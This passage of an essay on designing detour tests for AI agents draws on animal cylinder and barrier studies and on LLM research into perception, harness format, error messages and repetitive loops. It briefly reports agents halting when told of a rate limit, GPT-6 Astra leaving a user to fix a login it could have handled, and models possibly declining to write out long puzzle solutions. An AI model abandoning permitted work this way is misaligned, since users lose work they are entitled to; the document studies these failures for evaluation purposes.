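A better comparison would score the same wrong moves against altered copies of the real grid, with the agent and goal shifted by as many squares as the probe is usually off and as many walls removed as it usually misses. If around half of the wrong moves also fitted these altered grids, the decoded maps would explain little.

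#### How accurate the probes are

The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, and 76% at best. It labelled 83% to 99% of true goal squares as the goal, but gave the same label to several squares nearby. Its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were, on average, less than two squares off. It did worse on walls, which is a problem for studying detours. If a wall is missing from the decoded map, the model may not have represented it, or the probe may have failed to find it in the model's activity.

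Many of the errors in the decoded map seem to come from the probe. If the model were acting on the decoded map, its moves should fit that map better than the real grid, but about 87% of the moves were right on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded map. By a rough estimate from the published rates, moves that were right only on the real grid outnumbered those that were right only on the decoded map by more than six to one on the smallest grids. On the largest grids the two were about equal, so the decoded map may capture more of the model's own errors there.

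Arghal and colleagues think the decoded map does worse because it reduces an imprecise estimate to a single position. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps fitted the moves better than the real grid did. But some of this improvement is automatic, because adding candidates makes more moves count as right regardless of what the model encodes.

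#### Whether the map causes the moves

To test whether the model uses the information the probe decodes, the team copied internal activity from one run into another in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. They chose pairs of small grids that required different moves and that the model had handled correctly. If the copied activity contained the map the model was acting on, the model's move should have changed.

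Copying the activity of a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once changed it, but only at the squares of the grid or immediately before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is close to showing it a different grid, so we can learn little from this result about where the relevant information is or what form it takes. In a control where both grids called for the same move, the model's move stayed the same in all 144 attempts, so the procedure had not simply disrupted the model.

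The team think the information is spread over many layers, which is plausible. The model can also reread the drawing while it reasons, so changing its early representation of the drawing might not matter. Either way, the model's activity contains rough information about where the agent and the goal are, and many of its errors are consistent with that information, but the result does not show that a wrong map caused the wrong moves.

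An evaluator can test the cause more simply by correcting the supposed mistake. If the decoded map lacks a wall to the agent's right, the evaluator can mention that wall in the prompt. If the agent then stops walking into it, and mentioning an irrelevant wall doesn't have the same effect, misperception probably caused the collisions.

The team also tried to decode the model's plans. A probe predicted the model's next move correctly 42% of the time before the model reasoned and 66% of the time afterward, compared with 25% for random guessing. At best, probes predicted all of the first five moves correctly in only about 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Probes like these aren't yet accurate enough to show whether an agent had planned a detour before it got stuck.

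### Perception and harness in the newest models

Frontier models are far more capable than GPT-OSS-20B, but they still misread simple scenes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) has 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

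Errors this rare still matter in a long task. If an agent interprets each image correctly 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has only about a 54% chance of interpreting 20 images without a mistake. A single mistake about the obstacle may be enough to make it fail the task.

Other recent tests have also found weaknesses in perception. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 short questions about things people see easily, and reports consistent weaknesses in current models. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies the causes of 8,573 failures by 24 models to interpret images and video. Two thirds of the image failures were perceptual. In 15% of the image failures, the model assumed that two things were lined up in space because they overlapped in the picture. An agent that makes this error could easily think that a foreground object is blocking a path behind it.

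When at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. So an evaluator can't rule out a perceptual problem by showing that several other models get stuck at the same obstacle.

The harness can matter as much as the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made up of environments that people can solve. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the perfect score, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). We can't tell from the two scores which part of the setup mattered. But if we had seen only the standard score, we would naturally have attributed the missing 30 points to the model.

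The higher score is better evidence of what the model can do, as long as the adapted software does not solve part of the problem itself. For a detour test, the evaluator should use the same harness for the baseline, the skill tests and the blocked task. If the agent fails, all of them are worth repeating with a harness that presents observations or keeps records differently. If the agent reroutes under only one harness, the difference is not due to a change in its goal.

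### Parrots, cats and the size of the tube

Once an animal has seen the obstacle and chosen the way round, it still has to carry out the movement. The opaque trials of the cylinder task are meant to show that it can. But a movement the animal can make may still be awkward, and that can affect how often it gives in to temptation.

In *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* (2017), Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues gave the cylinder task to 38 parrots of four species. They expected the parrots to do well, because parrots have brains about as large and as dense in neurons as those of ravens and crows. But the parrots succeeded in only 45% of trials, compared with 96% for the crow family. All the parrots had lived with transparent panels, so unfamiliarity with the material is unlikely to explain the result.

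The tube had to be wide enough for the bird's head but too narrow for its body, so the team used three sizes:

| Species | Tube diameter | Average age | Correct trials | Correct, ignoring touches not aimed at the food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great green macaw | 11 cm | 2.3 years | 59% | 77% |
| Blue-throated macaw | 9 cm | 2.5 years | 51% | 67% |
| African grey parrot | 5 cm | 1 year | 34% | 35% |
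| Blue-headed macaw | 5 cm | 1 year | 33% | 36% |

The species with the larger tubes did better, but those animals were also larger and older, and the team suspect that the one-year-olds had not yet fully developed their restraint. Since each species got only one size of tube, the experiment can't separate the effect of tube size from the effects of body size and age.

The last column concerns a different problem, which is that the standard scoring counts any touch of the tube as an error. When Kabadayi and colleagues counted only touches aimed at the food, the average rose from 45% to 57%, with nearly all of the gain among the two larger macaws. In the last five trials, every error the great green macaws made was a touch aimed away from the food. These birds knew how to get the nut, and may have been exploring the tube or become bored. An AI agent's extra calls to a blocked tool may deserve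 the same scrutiny, because some may be attempts to find out what is wrong.

Bobrowicz and Osvath tested the same eight pet cats with tubes of two widths. The cats succeeded in about 98% of trials with tubes 18.5 cm wide. With tubes 9.5 cm wide, they succeeded in only 84% of trials when the tube was glass and 74% when it was plastic. Their results with the wide tubes would have ranked them close to ravens and chimpanzees, but their result with the small plastic tube would have ranked them well below dogs. Practice does not explain the difference, since the cats did the wide glass tube first and the wide plastic tube last.

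A wide tube differs from a narrow one in several ways. It has a larger opening, it was longer in this experiment, and the food lies further behind the wall. Bobrowicz and Osvath separated these features in two further experiments with seven of the cats:

- With a flat transparent barrier, they varied its length and the distance to the food. The cats succeeded in 96% to 99% of trials when the food was 4.5 or 9 cm behind the barrier, as in the small and large tubes. When the food touched the barrier, success fell to 63% with a short barrier and 47% with a long one.
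- With transparent boxes, they kept the distance at 4.5 cm and varied the length and the opening. The cats succeeded in 97% to 99% of trials with large openings and 84% to 87% with small ones. Length made no clear difference.

The size of the opening therefore probably explains most of the original gap. A cat can put its head into a wide tube and take the food with its mouth, but with a narrow tube it has to reach round with a paw. All the cats had shown with the opaque tubes that they could do this, and they always got the food in the end. But when the correct movement was harder, they more often went straight for the food first.

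This makes the usual control less reliable. An animal that passes the opaque version can make the movement, but its errors on the transparent version may still reflect how difficult that movement is. A better control is to make the detour itself easier and see whether the errors disappear.

### What makes an action hard for an AI agent

A software agent's harness can restrict what the agent can do. The most common restrictions are the format in which it must write its actions, the precision those actions require, and limits on steps and text.

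Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, found that 34% of an agent's actions were invalid when it had to write out each one in full, including the button or field it applied to. When the agent chose from a numbered list of possible actions, 2% were invalid. An agent that keeps trying to click a button that does not exist may look stuck or careless when it mainly has trouble with the format.

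However, a list can also hide the problem. Aghzal and colleagues found that agents that were unsure what to do picked arbitrary items from the list instead of inventing an action. If a new format reduces invalid actions without increasing successful detours, the agent probably has some other difficulty as well.

An agent needs precision to click on a small part of a screenshot or place a robot's gripper, as the shims and drawers in RoboQuest showed. The evaluator can enlarge the target, or let the agent name it and have the software click on it. Like giving the cat a wider tube, either change makes the movement easier while keeping the route and the goal the same.

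Limits on steps and text are easier to overlook because they may affect only the hardest cases. In the grid experiments, GPT-OSS-20B could not finish reasoning about large, dense grids even with 10,000 tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). Arghal and colleagues therefore set its reasoning effort to low for every grid. This was a sensible way to get an answer each time, but the poor maze results show only how the model performed at low effort.

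To test for any of these limits, the evaluator can give the agent the exact next step and see whether it can carry out that step through the same harness. If the agent succeeds, a problem with the controls is unlikely, at least for that step. If it fails, nothing it did at that point is evidence about its goal.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A well-known disagreement shows how hard it can be to tell a limit on output from a limit on ability. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used four puzzles of adjustable difficulty to test models that reason at length before answering. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten.

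The models had to list every move. They did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to or near zero by about ten discs. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the models also began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt helped little. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have a fundamental limit in reasoning.

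Alex Lawsen replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which names the AI model Claude Opus as its first author. The reply made three objections:

- The long solutions did not fit within the models' output limits, and some models said that they were stopping to save space.
- Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. With six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, nobody can get everyone across under the rules, yet the scoring counted these puzzles as failures.
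- When asked for a short program that prints the moves, models could solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs.

Lawsen later wrote that the paper had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but its objections deserve an answer whatever its origin.

The objection about impossible puzzles is correct, and those results should not count against the models. But it doesn't explain every failure, because one of the models also failed river crossings with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

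Output limits explain less of the collapse than the reply suggests. If a move takes about ten tokens, ten discs require roughly 10,000 tokens, and the models could use up to 64,000. The collapse came before the full list of moves would have stopped fitting, which would happen at about 13 discs, or somewhat earlier if a model also drafts the moves while reasoning.

The program is good evidence that the models knew the method, although they could have memorised it, since solving the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. Writing out a thousand moves without an error is a different skill. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete 31 moves in 97% of attempts, but 1,023 moves in only 36%. Such errors would also explain why supplying the method did not help, since the models already knew it.

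*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated parts of the original study and found evidence for each side. When the river crossings were limited to solvable ones, models handled more than 100 pairs. In the Tower of Hanoi, models still struggled at around eight discs, even when asked for the solution in small stages, which greatly shortened each answer.

The drop in reasoning matters most for judging goals. A model that cuts its work short may have lost track of the puzzle, or it may have decided that nobody wants a list of a thousand moves. Accuracy is zero either way, so an evaluator needs other tests to separate the two. The evaluator can state that the complete list is required, accept a program instead, and ask for the next ten moves from a position in the middle. If the model can give the next ten moves from any position but won't write the full list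 even with ample room, its failure has more to do with willingness than ability.

### Giving web agents a human plan

Aghzal and colleagues more directly separated knowing what to do from doing it, by giving agents plans that people had checked. They used 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store. Experts had already marked the essential stages of each task. GPT-5 nano, a small model, turned these stages into short plans, which the researchers corrected by hand.

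With these plans, GPT-5 nano completed every stage in 38.5% of cases and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%. The human plans worked better than the ones GPT-5 nano wrote in ordinary language, so planning was part of the problem. But GPT-5 nano still failed nearly two thirds of the tasks even with a good plan, so the team conclude that carrying out the steps is the main bottleneck.

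All three models are small and no longer current, so the rates are weak evidence about today's best agents. A language model judged whether each task had succeeded, and the researchers hand-checked only a sample of its verdicts. The design is still useful for detour tests. If an agent fails even with the alternative route written out for it, the evaluator has no reason to blame the failure on not thinking of the route, and should check whether the agent can carry it out before asking whether it has the goal.

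Execution here includes perception, because the agents received each page as structured text and had to work out which element to use and whether an action had worked. About 34% of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page. When it went directly to a web address, the page did not exist 32% of the time. Some of these actions could equally come from aimless persistence or from an agent that has misread the page and is trying hard to finish the task.

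Agents did considerably better when the team let them revise their plan once after failing at a stage, using what they had seen of the site. The revised plans resembled the human plans less than the originals had, but the agents completed more of their stages and succeeded at more tasks. An agent that gets only one attempt on an unfamiliar site has to guess how the site works, so a failed detour there may only show that it guessed wrong.

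## Varying how noticeable the obstacle is

An agent may describe an obstacle correctly when asked and take the detour when told to, yet fail the main test. It may have overlooked the obstacle while busy with the task, or noticed it and been unable to resist the blocked route. To find out which, an evaluator can repeat the test with the obstacle made more or less noticeable.

Two kinds of salience matter: how easily the agent can tell that its usual way is blocked (the salience of the obstacle), and how strongly the goal, or the usual shortcut to it, attracts the agent (the salience of the lure). For Köhler's dog, the lure was food just behind the wire. For a software agent, it is often a tool that has always worked before and whose name matches the task.

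| If the agent | Announcing the obstacle should | Hiding the lure should |
|---|---|---|
| missed the obstacle | restore the detour | change little |
| could not hold back | change little | restore the detour |
| did not know the other route or could not take it | change little | change little |
| took the obstacle as a prohibition | change little, or make it stop sooner | change little |
| had a weak goal, another goal or none | change little | change little |

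If neither change helps, this experiment can't distinguish between the last three explanations. The predictions could also fail, because an announcement saves the agent the work of finding out what went wrong, and that alone could help a weakly motivated agent. But an agent that reroutes after either change has at least shown that it will take the detour to reach the goal when conditions are easier.

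### Mice, ravens and see-through walls

Animal researchers usually change the salience of the goal and the obstacle together. Replacing a transparent wall with an opaque one hides the food but also makes the wall easier to see, so an animal that then does better may have felt less temptation or may have noticed the wall. Comparing two kinds of fence comes closer to separating these explanations. According to the review by Kabadayi and colleagues, chickens get around a fence more easily when its bars are horizontal than when they are vertical, probably because vertical bars give a moving bird a better view of the goal.

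In *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers*, Juszczak and Miller (2016) tested mice in a shallow tank of water with a dark platform they could climb onto. Each mouse first had six trials without a barrier, and the mice soon learned to swim straight to the platform. The researchers then put a V-shaped barrier against the platform and gave each mouse twelve detour trials over two days.

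| Barrier | Mice | View of the platform | Time spent directly in front of the barrier | First clear improvement in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | 11 | Clear | Rose sharply | 11th trial |
| Transparent with white stripes | 11 | Partial | Little change | 6th trial |
| Painted white | 12 | None | Little change | 11th trial |

Only the mice with the fully transparent barrier kept scratching at it or returning to the spot in front of the platform. The mice with the white barrier didn't linger there, yet they took just as many trials to improve. Juszczak and Miller suspect that these mice had trouble seeing the edges of a white barrier in a white tank. If so, the two groups were slow for different reasons: the sight of the platform held one group back, and the other couldn't make out the obstacle. Someone who had recorded only how long the mice took to reach the platform would have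 missed this. (Two mice in the transparent group also raised its average by clinging to the edge of the barrier for half a minute or more.)

The researchers did not test an obvious condition, a barrier that is easy to see and hides the platform completely, such as a black one. They avoided it because mice that had learned to swim to a dark platform might also have swum to a dark barrier.

About two weeks later, the mice practised again with their own type of barrier, and the next day all of them faced the transparent one. The mice that had learned on white or striped barriers got round it as quickly as those that had learned on the transparent one, even on the first trial. The white-barrier group started swimming more directly towards the platform now that they could see it, so the platform still attracted them, but it no longer slowed them down. A lure may slow an animal mainly while it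 is still looking for a way round. An evaluator who lets an agent practise the detour first could therefore erase the effect this experiment is meant to measure.

Young ravens show a similar order of difficulty. Kabadayi, Jacobs and Osvath (2017), in *The Development of Motor Self-Regulation in Ravens*, tested four chicks from their sixth week of life, with ten trials a week on each of three tasks. On average, the chicks first got a perfect score at 7.5 weeks with both an opaque cylinder and a wire-mesh barrier, and at 9.75 weeks with a transparent cylinder. Each chick mastered the mesh before the transparent cylinder.

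The team attribute the delay mainly to the slow development of restraint. Mesh partly hides the reward, which should make the reward less tempting. But a bird can also see mesh more easily than clear plastic, and it had to walk round the mesh, whereas it only had to put its head into the cylinder. The comparison between the two cylinders has fewer confounds, although the visibility of both the wall and the reward still differs.

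A fifth chick, which had never encountered a transparent object, started the tests at ten weeks, by which age the others had passed every test. She was perfect with the opaque cylinder and the mesh from the start. With the transparent cylinder, she succeeded in 3 of 10 trials in her first week, 5 in her second and 10 in her third. Her early failures suggest that experience with transparent objects matters as well as age, though one bird isn't enough to be sure.

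The opaque cylinder also created a problem. Very young ravens don't yet search for things that have gone out of sight, so hiding the lure can also hide the goal. The equivalent mistake with a language model would be to remove the blocked tool along with the only text that explains what the user wants.

### Six versions of the same failure

In software, an evaluator can vary the obstacle and the lure separately. Suppose again that an agent needs a sales figure and its first call to the sales database fails. The evaluator varies how clearly the reply shows the failure and whether the database stays on the agent's list of tools afterwards. Testing every combination of the two is called a factorial design.

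| What the first call returns | Database stays on the list | Database leaves the list after the call |
|---|---|---|
| Silent failure: a figure for the wrong month, in the usual format | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Vague error: "Operation failed." | Version 3 | Version 4 |
| Explicit error: "The sales database is down for the rest of the day." | Version 5 | Version 6 |

In all six versions, the database would fail again if the agent called it, and another permitted tool holds the figure. If the agent finds the figure in 20% of runs after the vague error and 75% after the explicit one, with the database still on the tool list, it probably hadn't understood from the vague error that the database would keep failing. If the rate stays at 20% after the explicit error and reaches 75% only when the database is removed from the list, the agent probably had trouble stopping itself from calling the database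 again. If the rate rises only when the evaluator makes both changes, the agent may have both problems.

When a tool is removed, the agent also learns that it no longer works, so the improvement from version 1 to version 2 is ambiguous. Versions 5 and 6 test restraint best because in both the agent has already read that the database is down. Even then, an agent that keeps calling the database may doubt the message and be checking whether the service has recovered. The evaluator can ask a copy of the agent whether it expects the next call to work.

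Removing a tool also makes a lucky guess more likely, because fewer are left to choose from. Replacing it with an irrelevant tool solves this.

Testing six versions takes many runs. With 50 runs per version, the difference between two success rates near 50% is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. To find out whether removing the tool helps more after one message than after another, the evaluator has to compare two such differences, which raises the uncertainty to about 28 points.

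### What clearer errors do to language models

None of the experiments covered here ran all six versions, but several varied the message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 tasks. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so some of the apparent noticing was probably a habit of raising concerns.

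Agents noticed three kinds of explicit error (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) at nearly identical rates, although each calls for a different response. Whether they notice seems to depend more on the presence of an error message than on what has gone wrong.

Agents reached the same final state as in a run without faults about equally often whether they noticed the fault (55.6% of trials) or not (55.7%). This comparison understates the benefit of noticing, because wrong values were hard to notice but often did little damage to the final state. When Kraishan compared trials with the same kind of fault, agents that noticed it recovered somewhat more often, though part of this was due to differences between models. Reasoning models noticed faults less often than their ordinary counterparts but changed their next action more often. An evaluator should therefore record separately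 whether the agent noticed the fault, whether it changed course and whether it reached the goal.

Silent failures were also much harder for agents to handle in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. When a permanently broken tool returned plausible wrong results instead of an error message, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate fell from 27% to 6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 30% to 9%. With the warning about unreliable tools, their success rates were 25% and 34%. Kraishan found no such gain from telling agents to check every result, but that instruction, unlike the warning, did not mention other tools or stopping.

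A clearer message can make things worse, too. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, studied errors from servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. They saved a task just as a call failed, and continued it from that point with different error messages. Five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, recovered at these average rates:

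| Cause of the failure | "Operation failed." | Cause stated | Cause and correct next call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or format in the agent's own call | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Expired login | 61% | 82% | 84% |
| Missing permission | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| Rate limit reached | 59% | 5% | 88% |

The results for the expired login are what we would expect if the agents had not understood the obstacle. Stating the cause in the message raised recovery by 21 points, and naming the login tool added almost nothing. When the mistake was in the agent's own call, the agent could see it there, and the message made little difference to recovery.

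The rate limit gave the opposite result. After the vague message, many agents tried again, which worked because the server didn't enforce a wait. When told that they had reached a limit, agents nearly always stopped. They had probably understood the obstacle better and taken it as a reason not to continue. An explicit error is therefore a poor test of whether agents notice an obstacle if they could read it as an instruction to stop.

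The message must not reveal the detour, as the missing-permission case shows. Stating the cause didn't improve recovery, but naming the tool that would fix it raised recovery from 0% to 53%. The agents could carry out the repair, but the improvement doesn't show whether they had noticed the obstacle, because the message also told them what to do next.

Bad advice can also make agents less likely to recover. When Xu and Wu added an instruction to run a terminal command, which the agents could not do, recovery from an expired login fell from 82% to 45%. GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate fell from 75% to 6%, although it still had the login tool. In most of its failures, it left the user to fix the problem.

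### What to hold constant

Between the six versions, only the clarity of the failure and the presence of the blocked tool should change. The following need to stay the same:

- **The situation.** The evaluator copies one run at the moment of the failed call and continues every version from there, as Xu and Wu did.
- **The form of the message.** It should have a similar length, the same apparent sender and the same position, which alone changed what models did next in the tests by Woo and colleagues.
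- **The record of the failed call.** It should stay in the conversation even when the tool leaves the list. Deleting it made some Llama models much worse at stopping when they should, and such records can also affect how often an agent repeats itself.
- **The way round.** The alternative tool keeps its name, description and position, and the agent has the same number of steps left to use it.
- **Permission.** The general instructions say in every version that the agent may use other tools and may report failure.
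- **Advice.** No message mentions another tool or suggests what to do next.

The last rule excludes some otherwise good messages, such as the one in *Hell or High Water*, which would both announce the obstacle and instruct the agent to go around it.

An error message can also hint at the detour without mentioning it. For example, "No authenticated session exists" strongly suggests logging in. To check for such hints, the evaluator can show a fresh copy of the model only the message and the list of tools, not the task, and ask which tool it would use next. If the model picks the tool for the detour much more often after the explicit error than after the vague one, the explicit error contains a hint.

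### The covered puzzle box

Changing how visible an obstacle is can easily change how much information the model has, as one RoboQuest task shows. The robot has to open a wooden box by sliding bolts in the right order, because some bolts block others. In some versions, the model can see which bolt blocks which. In others, a cover hides this but leaves the handles visible, so the model has to work out the order by pulling bolts and watching what moves.

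Liu and colleagues compared the two versions on boxes with four or five bolts:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without the cover | 94.4% | 94.4% | 72.2% |
| Success with the cover | 96.4% | 36.8% | 60.1% |
| Average decisions without the cover | 85 | 94 | 106 |
| Average decisions with the cover | 120 | 176 | 150 |

Each model played only 50 puzzle boxes, including some with six bolts, so GPT-6.1 Sol's drop could easily be chance, but Opus 5.5's drop is far too large for that. Across all its puzzle boxes, Opus 5.5 failed 16 episodes, leaving 26 requirements unmet, such as unlocking a bolt. In 12 of these 26 cases, the robot had pulled a blocked bolt three or more times without changing its plan.

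The instructions for every box said that bolts lock the lid and that a part moves only when nothing blocks it, so Opus 5.5 had read that there was an obstacle of this kind. The cover did more than make the obstacle less noticeable. It hid which bolt was in the way, and knowing that was most of the solution. Removing the cover therefore gives away much of the solution, as an error message does when it names the alternative tool.

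The result therefore fits at least two explanations. Opus 5.5 may have seen that a bolt was stuck but been bad at working out why, or it may not have noticed that the bolt hadn't moved. The software confirmed only that it had accepted a command, so the model had to judge the outcome from camera images, and it kept only the images from its two latest observations.

Two extra versions would help separate these explanations. In the first, the cover stays on and a line of text after each pull shows whether the bolt moved. In the second, the text also identifies the blocking bolt. If Opus 5.5 succeeds again in the first version, it had probably been failing to notice whether its pulls worked. If it succeeds only in the second, the difficulty was working out the hidden order.

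GPT-6 Astra's result shows that a model can find the order with the cover on, though Astra needed about 35 more decisions to do so. The success rate alone would not show that the cover made the task harder for Astra, which suggests looking at effort as well as success.

### When worse observations help

In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) found a case in which a clearer view of the obstacle apparently hurt, even though the message contained no misleading advice. They used a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts, each of which can move only when certain others are in the right position. The agent had 20 moves to free one particular part.

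In the physical version, OpenAI's o1 chose the moves and a robot arm carried them out. The model received colour photographs, photographs with depth information, or an exact written description of every part's position. It solved 8 of 10 trials in each condition. All eight successes came within 11 moves with photographs and within 15 with exact descriptions, even though the model misread the result of a move more often with photographs (about 22% of the time, compared with 5%).

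Ten trials per condition are too few to prove much, so Zenkri and Brock tested the idea in a simulation. GPT-4o received written descriptions, and the software had a fixed probability of reporting the opposite of what the model's last move had done. They ran 30 trials at each of seven error rates, from 0% to 60%. The model solved 23.3% of the trials when all reports were accurate. Success peaked at roughly two thirds of the trials, about 2.85 times that rate, when 40% of the reports were false, and fell at higher error rates.

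A report that is wrong 40% of the time is close to a coin toss. If a part is equally likely to have moved or not, the report carries only about 3% as much information as an accurate one, so it is very unlikely that GPT-4o was reasoning better about the puzzle.

The researchers found a more plausible explanation in the sequences of moves. When reports were accurate, the model repeated some series of three or more moves in about 80% of trials. At the 40% error rate, it did so about a quarter less often, and conditions with fewer repeated series tended to have more successes. A false report may lead the model to try another part when an accurate report that nothing had changed would have given it little reason to. Comparing the model with an agent that picks parts at random would show how much of the gain came just from more varied moves.

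Both models are old, and all the trials used the same puzzle. Zenkri and Brock treat the simulation as evidence for a possible mechanism, not as a direct explanation of what happened with the robot. But Xu and Wu's rate-limit result is similar, and it comes from much newer models. The vaguer message led to far more successes, in that case because it didn't discourage the agents from trying again.

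An evaluator therefore can't assume that an agent had trouble seeing the obstacle if it does better with less information, or that it had already noticed the obstacle if a clear announcement doesn't help. The announcement might help the agent notice the obstacle but also make it more likely to repeat itself or stop, and these effects could cancel out. A useful control is to add an irrelevant line of text to the vague error and change that line after every call. If the agent reroutes as often with that line as it does after the explicit error, the explicit error may have helped more by interrupting the agent than by telling it that its route was closed.

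## Finding out why an agent repeats a blocked action

An agent that keeps going back to a blocked route may not care much about the goal, or it may be pursuing the goal hard, like the persistent pheasants that pecked most at the transparent barrier. Unlike a bird, a language model may also repeat the action because the text of its failed attempt is still in its context, and language models tend to copy what they read. To tell which explanation is right, the evaluator has to recognise the loop, break it in several ways, and see which ways let the agent reach the goal.

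### What counts as a loop

A loop is a run of repeated actions in the same observed state, without progress. An agent that presses "next page" ten times is not in a loop, because it sees a new page each time. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a step as a loop only if the agent repeats an earlier tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result. The paper found that 29.9% of the repeated calls made by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, returned something new. A rule that checked only the calls would have wrongly flagged all of these as loops.

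Researchers use several other rules to detect repetition. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) flags an agent that makes an identical call three or more turns in a row, which happened in 12.4% of one model's runs and 28.9% of another's. This rule is easy to program, but it ignores what the calls return and misses an agent that alternates between two useless calls. *CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that click and type on a screen, also looks for repeating patterns of two to four actions and treats clicks on nearly the same spot as the same action. When one of its rules detects a possible loop, CANDID asks the model to confirm that the next action would continue the loop before intervening.

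Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, combine state and action in a way that suits detour tests. Adapted slightly, their rule works like this:

1. Write each action in a standard form, so that spacing and the order of arguments make no difference.
2. Describe the state by what the agent can observe, such as its location and the available actions. Leave out the step number and the history, which change even when the agent is getting nowhere.
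3. Flag an action if the agent has already taken it twice in the same state and now proposes it a third time.
4. Check whether trying again could have worked.

The last step is needed because sensible retries after a temporary fault look exactly like loops, and some models retry too little. When Woo and colleagues gave six open models a temporary error in the usual format, five repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. Using a permanent fault and a clear error message prevents most cases where a sensible retry is mistaken for a loop.

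An agent can also repeat itself and still succeed. Yu and colleagues tested Jev, a fast model that scores a list of permitted actions without writing out its reasoning. By their rule, it repeated itself in 44 of 134 simulated household tasks, and it completed 14 of these. On two other sets of tasks, it completed 3 of 64 and 7 of 51.

A loop in a failed run also doesn't prove that the loop caused the failure. A run that isn't succeeding usually continues until the steps run out, which gives the agent more time to repeat itself, so loops would be more common in failed runs even if they never caused failure. Chen and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its runs with loops and 12% of those without. But they also trained Qwen3-8B to avoid loops by imitating the first different action it had taken after each loop. The share of tasks with loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, while success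 hardly changed (25.1% to 25.9%). The trained model mostly failed in fewer steps. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the same kind of training raised success from 37.7% to 44.8%, so loops had probably caused some of its failures.

### When recording a failure makes a repeat more likely

A harness normally adds a failed call and its error message to the transcript and lets the model continue. The error is supposed to discourage the model from repeating the call. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested whether it does, using six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. All six worked in a simulated office with twelve tools, and three also repaired short Python programs.

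Gumaan made each failing call by altering a correct one, for example by dropping a required argument. All the models therefore faced the same mistakes. The main measure is the corrective gain:

corrective gain = log(probability of the failed call before the attempt) − log(probability of the same call once the failure is on record)

A positive gain means that recording the failure makes a repeat less likely, as intended. In the office tasks, the gain was negative for all six models, and for at least 90% of the items with each model. On average, recording the failure made each token of the failed call about 2.8 times as likely.

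The effect is easier to see with a fixed choice of four calls: the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterward, when individual models ranged from 0.25 to 0.88.

A higher probability does not always change what a model does. If the models had always written the likeliest next token, they would have repeated the failed call word for word on 19% of the items, compared with 0% before the failure. Nearly all of these repeats would have come from three models in the SmolLM2 family, and two of the other models would never have repeated the call.

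#### Copying and meaning

Recording a failed call puts its text in front of the model and also tells the model that it failed. To separate these effects, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral reply that only acknowledged the call:

copying = log(probability after the neutral reply) − log(probability before the attempt)

meaning = log(probability after the error) − log(probability after the neutral reply)

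The two effects add up to the total change, which is the corrective gain with its sign reversed. In the office tasks, the total was about 17.4 in natural-log units, and copying contributed 14.5 of it, or 83%. The meaning of the error contributed the rest. It also made repetition more likely, perhaps because an error message often names the tool and the argument again. In the programming tasks, the meaning of the error discouraged repetition a little, so the models were not completely unable to read errors, but copying had a much larger effect.

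Several checks support this explanation. Shortening the error message or adding a hint about the correct call made no measurable difference, but quoting the failed call in the message made a repeat more likely. A second identical failure made a repeat even more likely. Replacing the failed call in the transcript with a different failed call removed most of the effect on the original call.

Both the failed call and the correct one became more likely, but the failed call's probability rose much more. Copying may make every similar call more likely, which could explain the correct call's increase, since it shares most of its text with the failed call.

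#### Which remedies worked

Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, act freely on 24 office tasks with up to six steps each. It always wrote the most likely next token.

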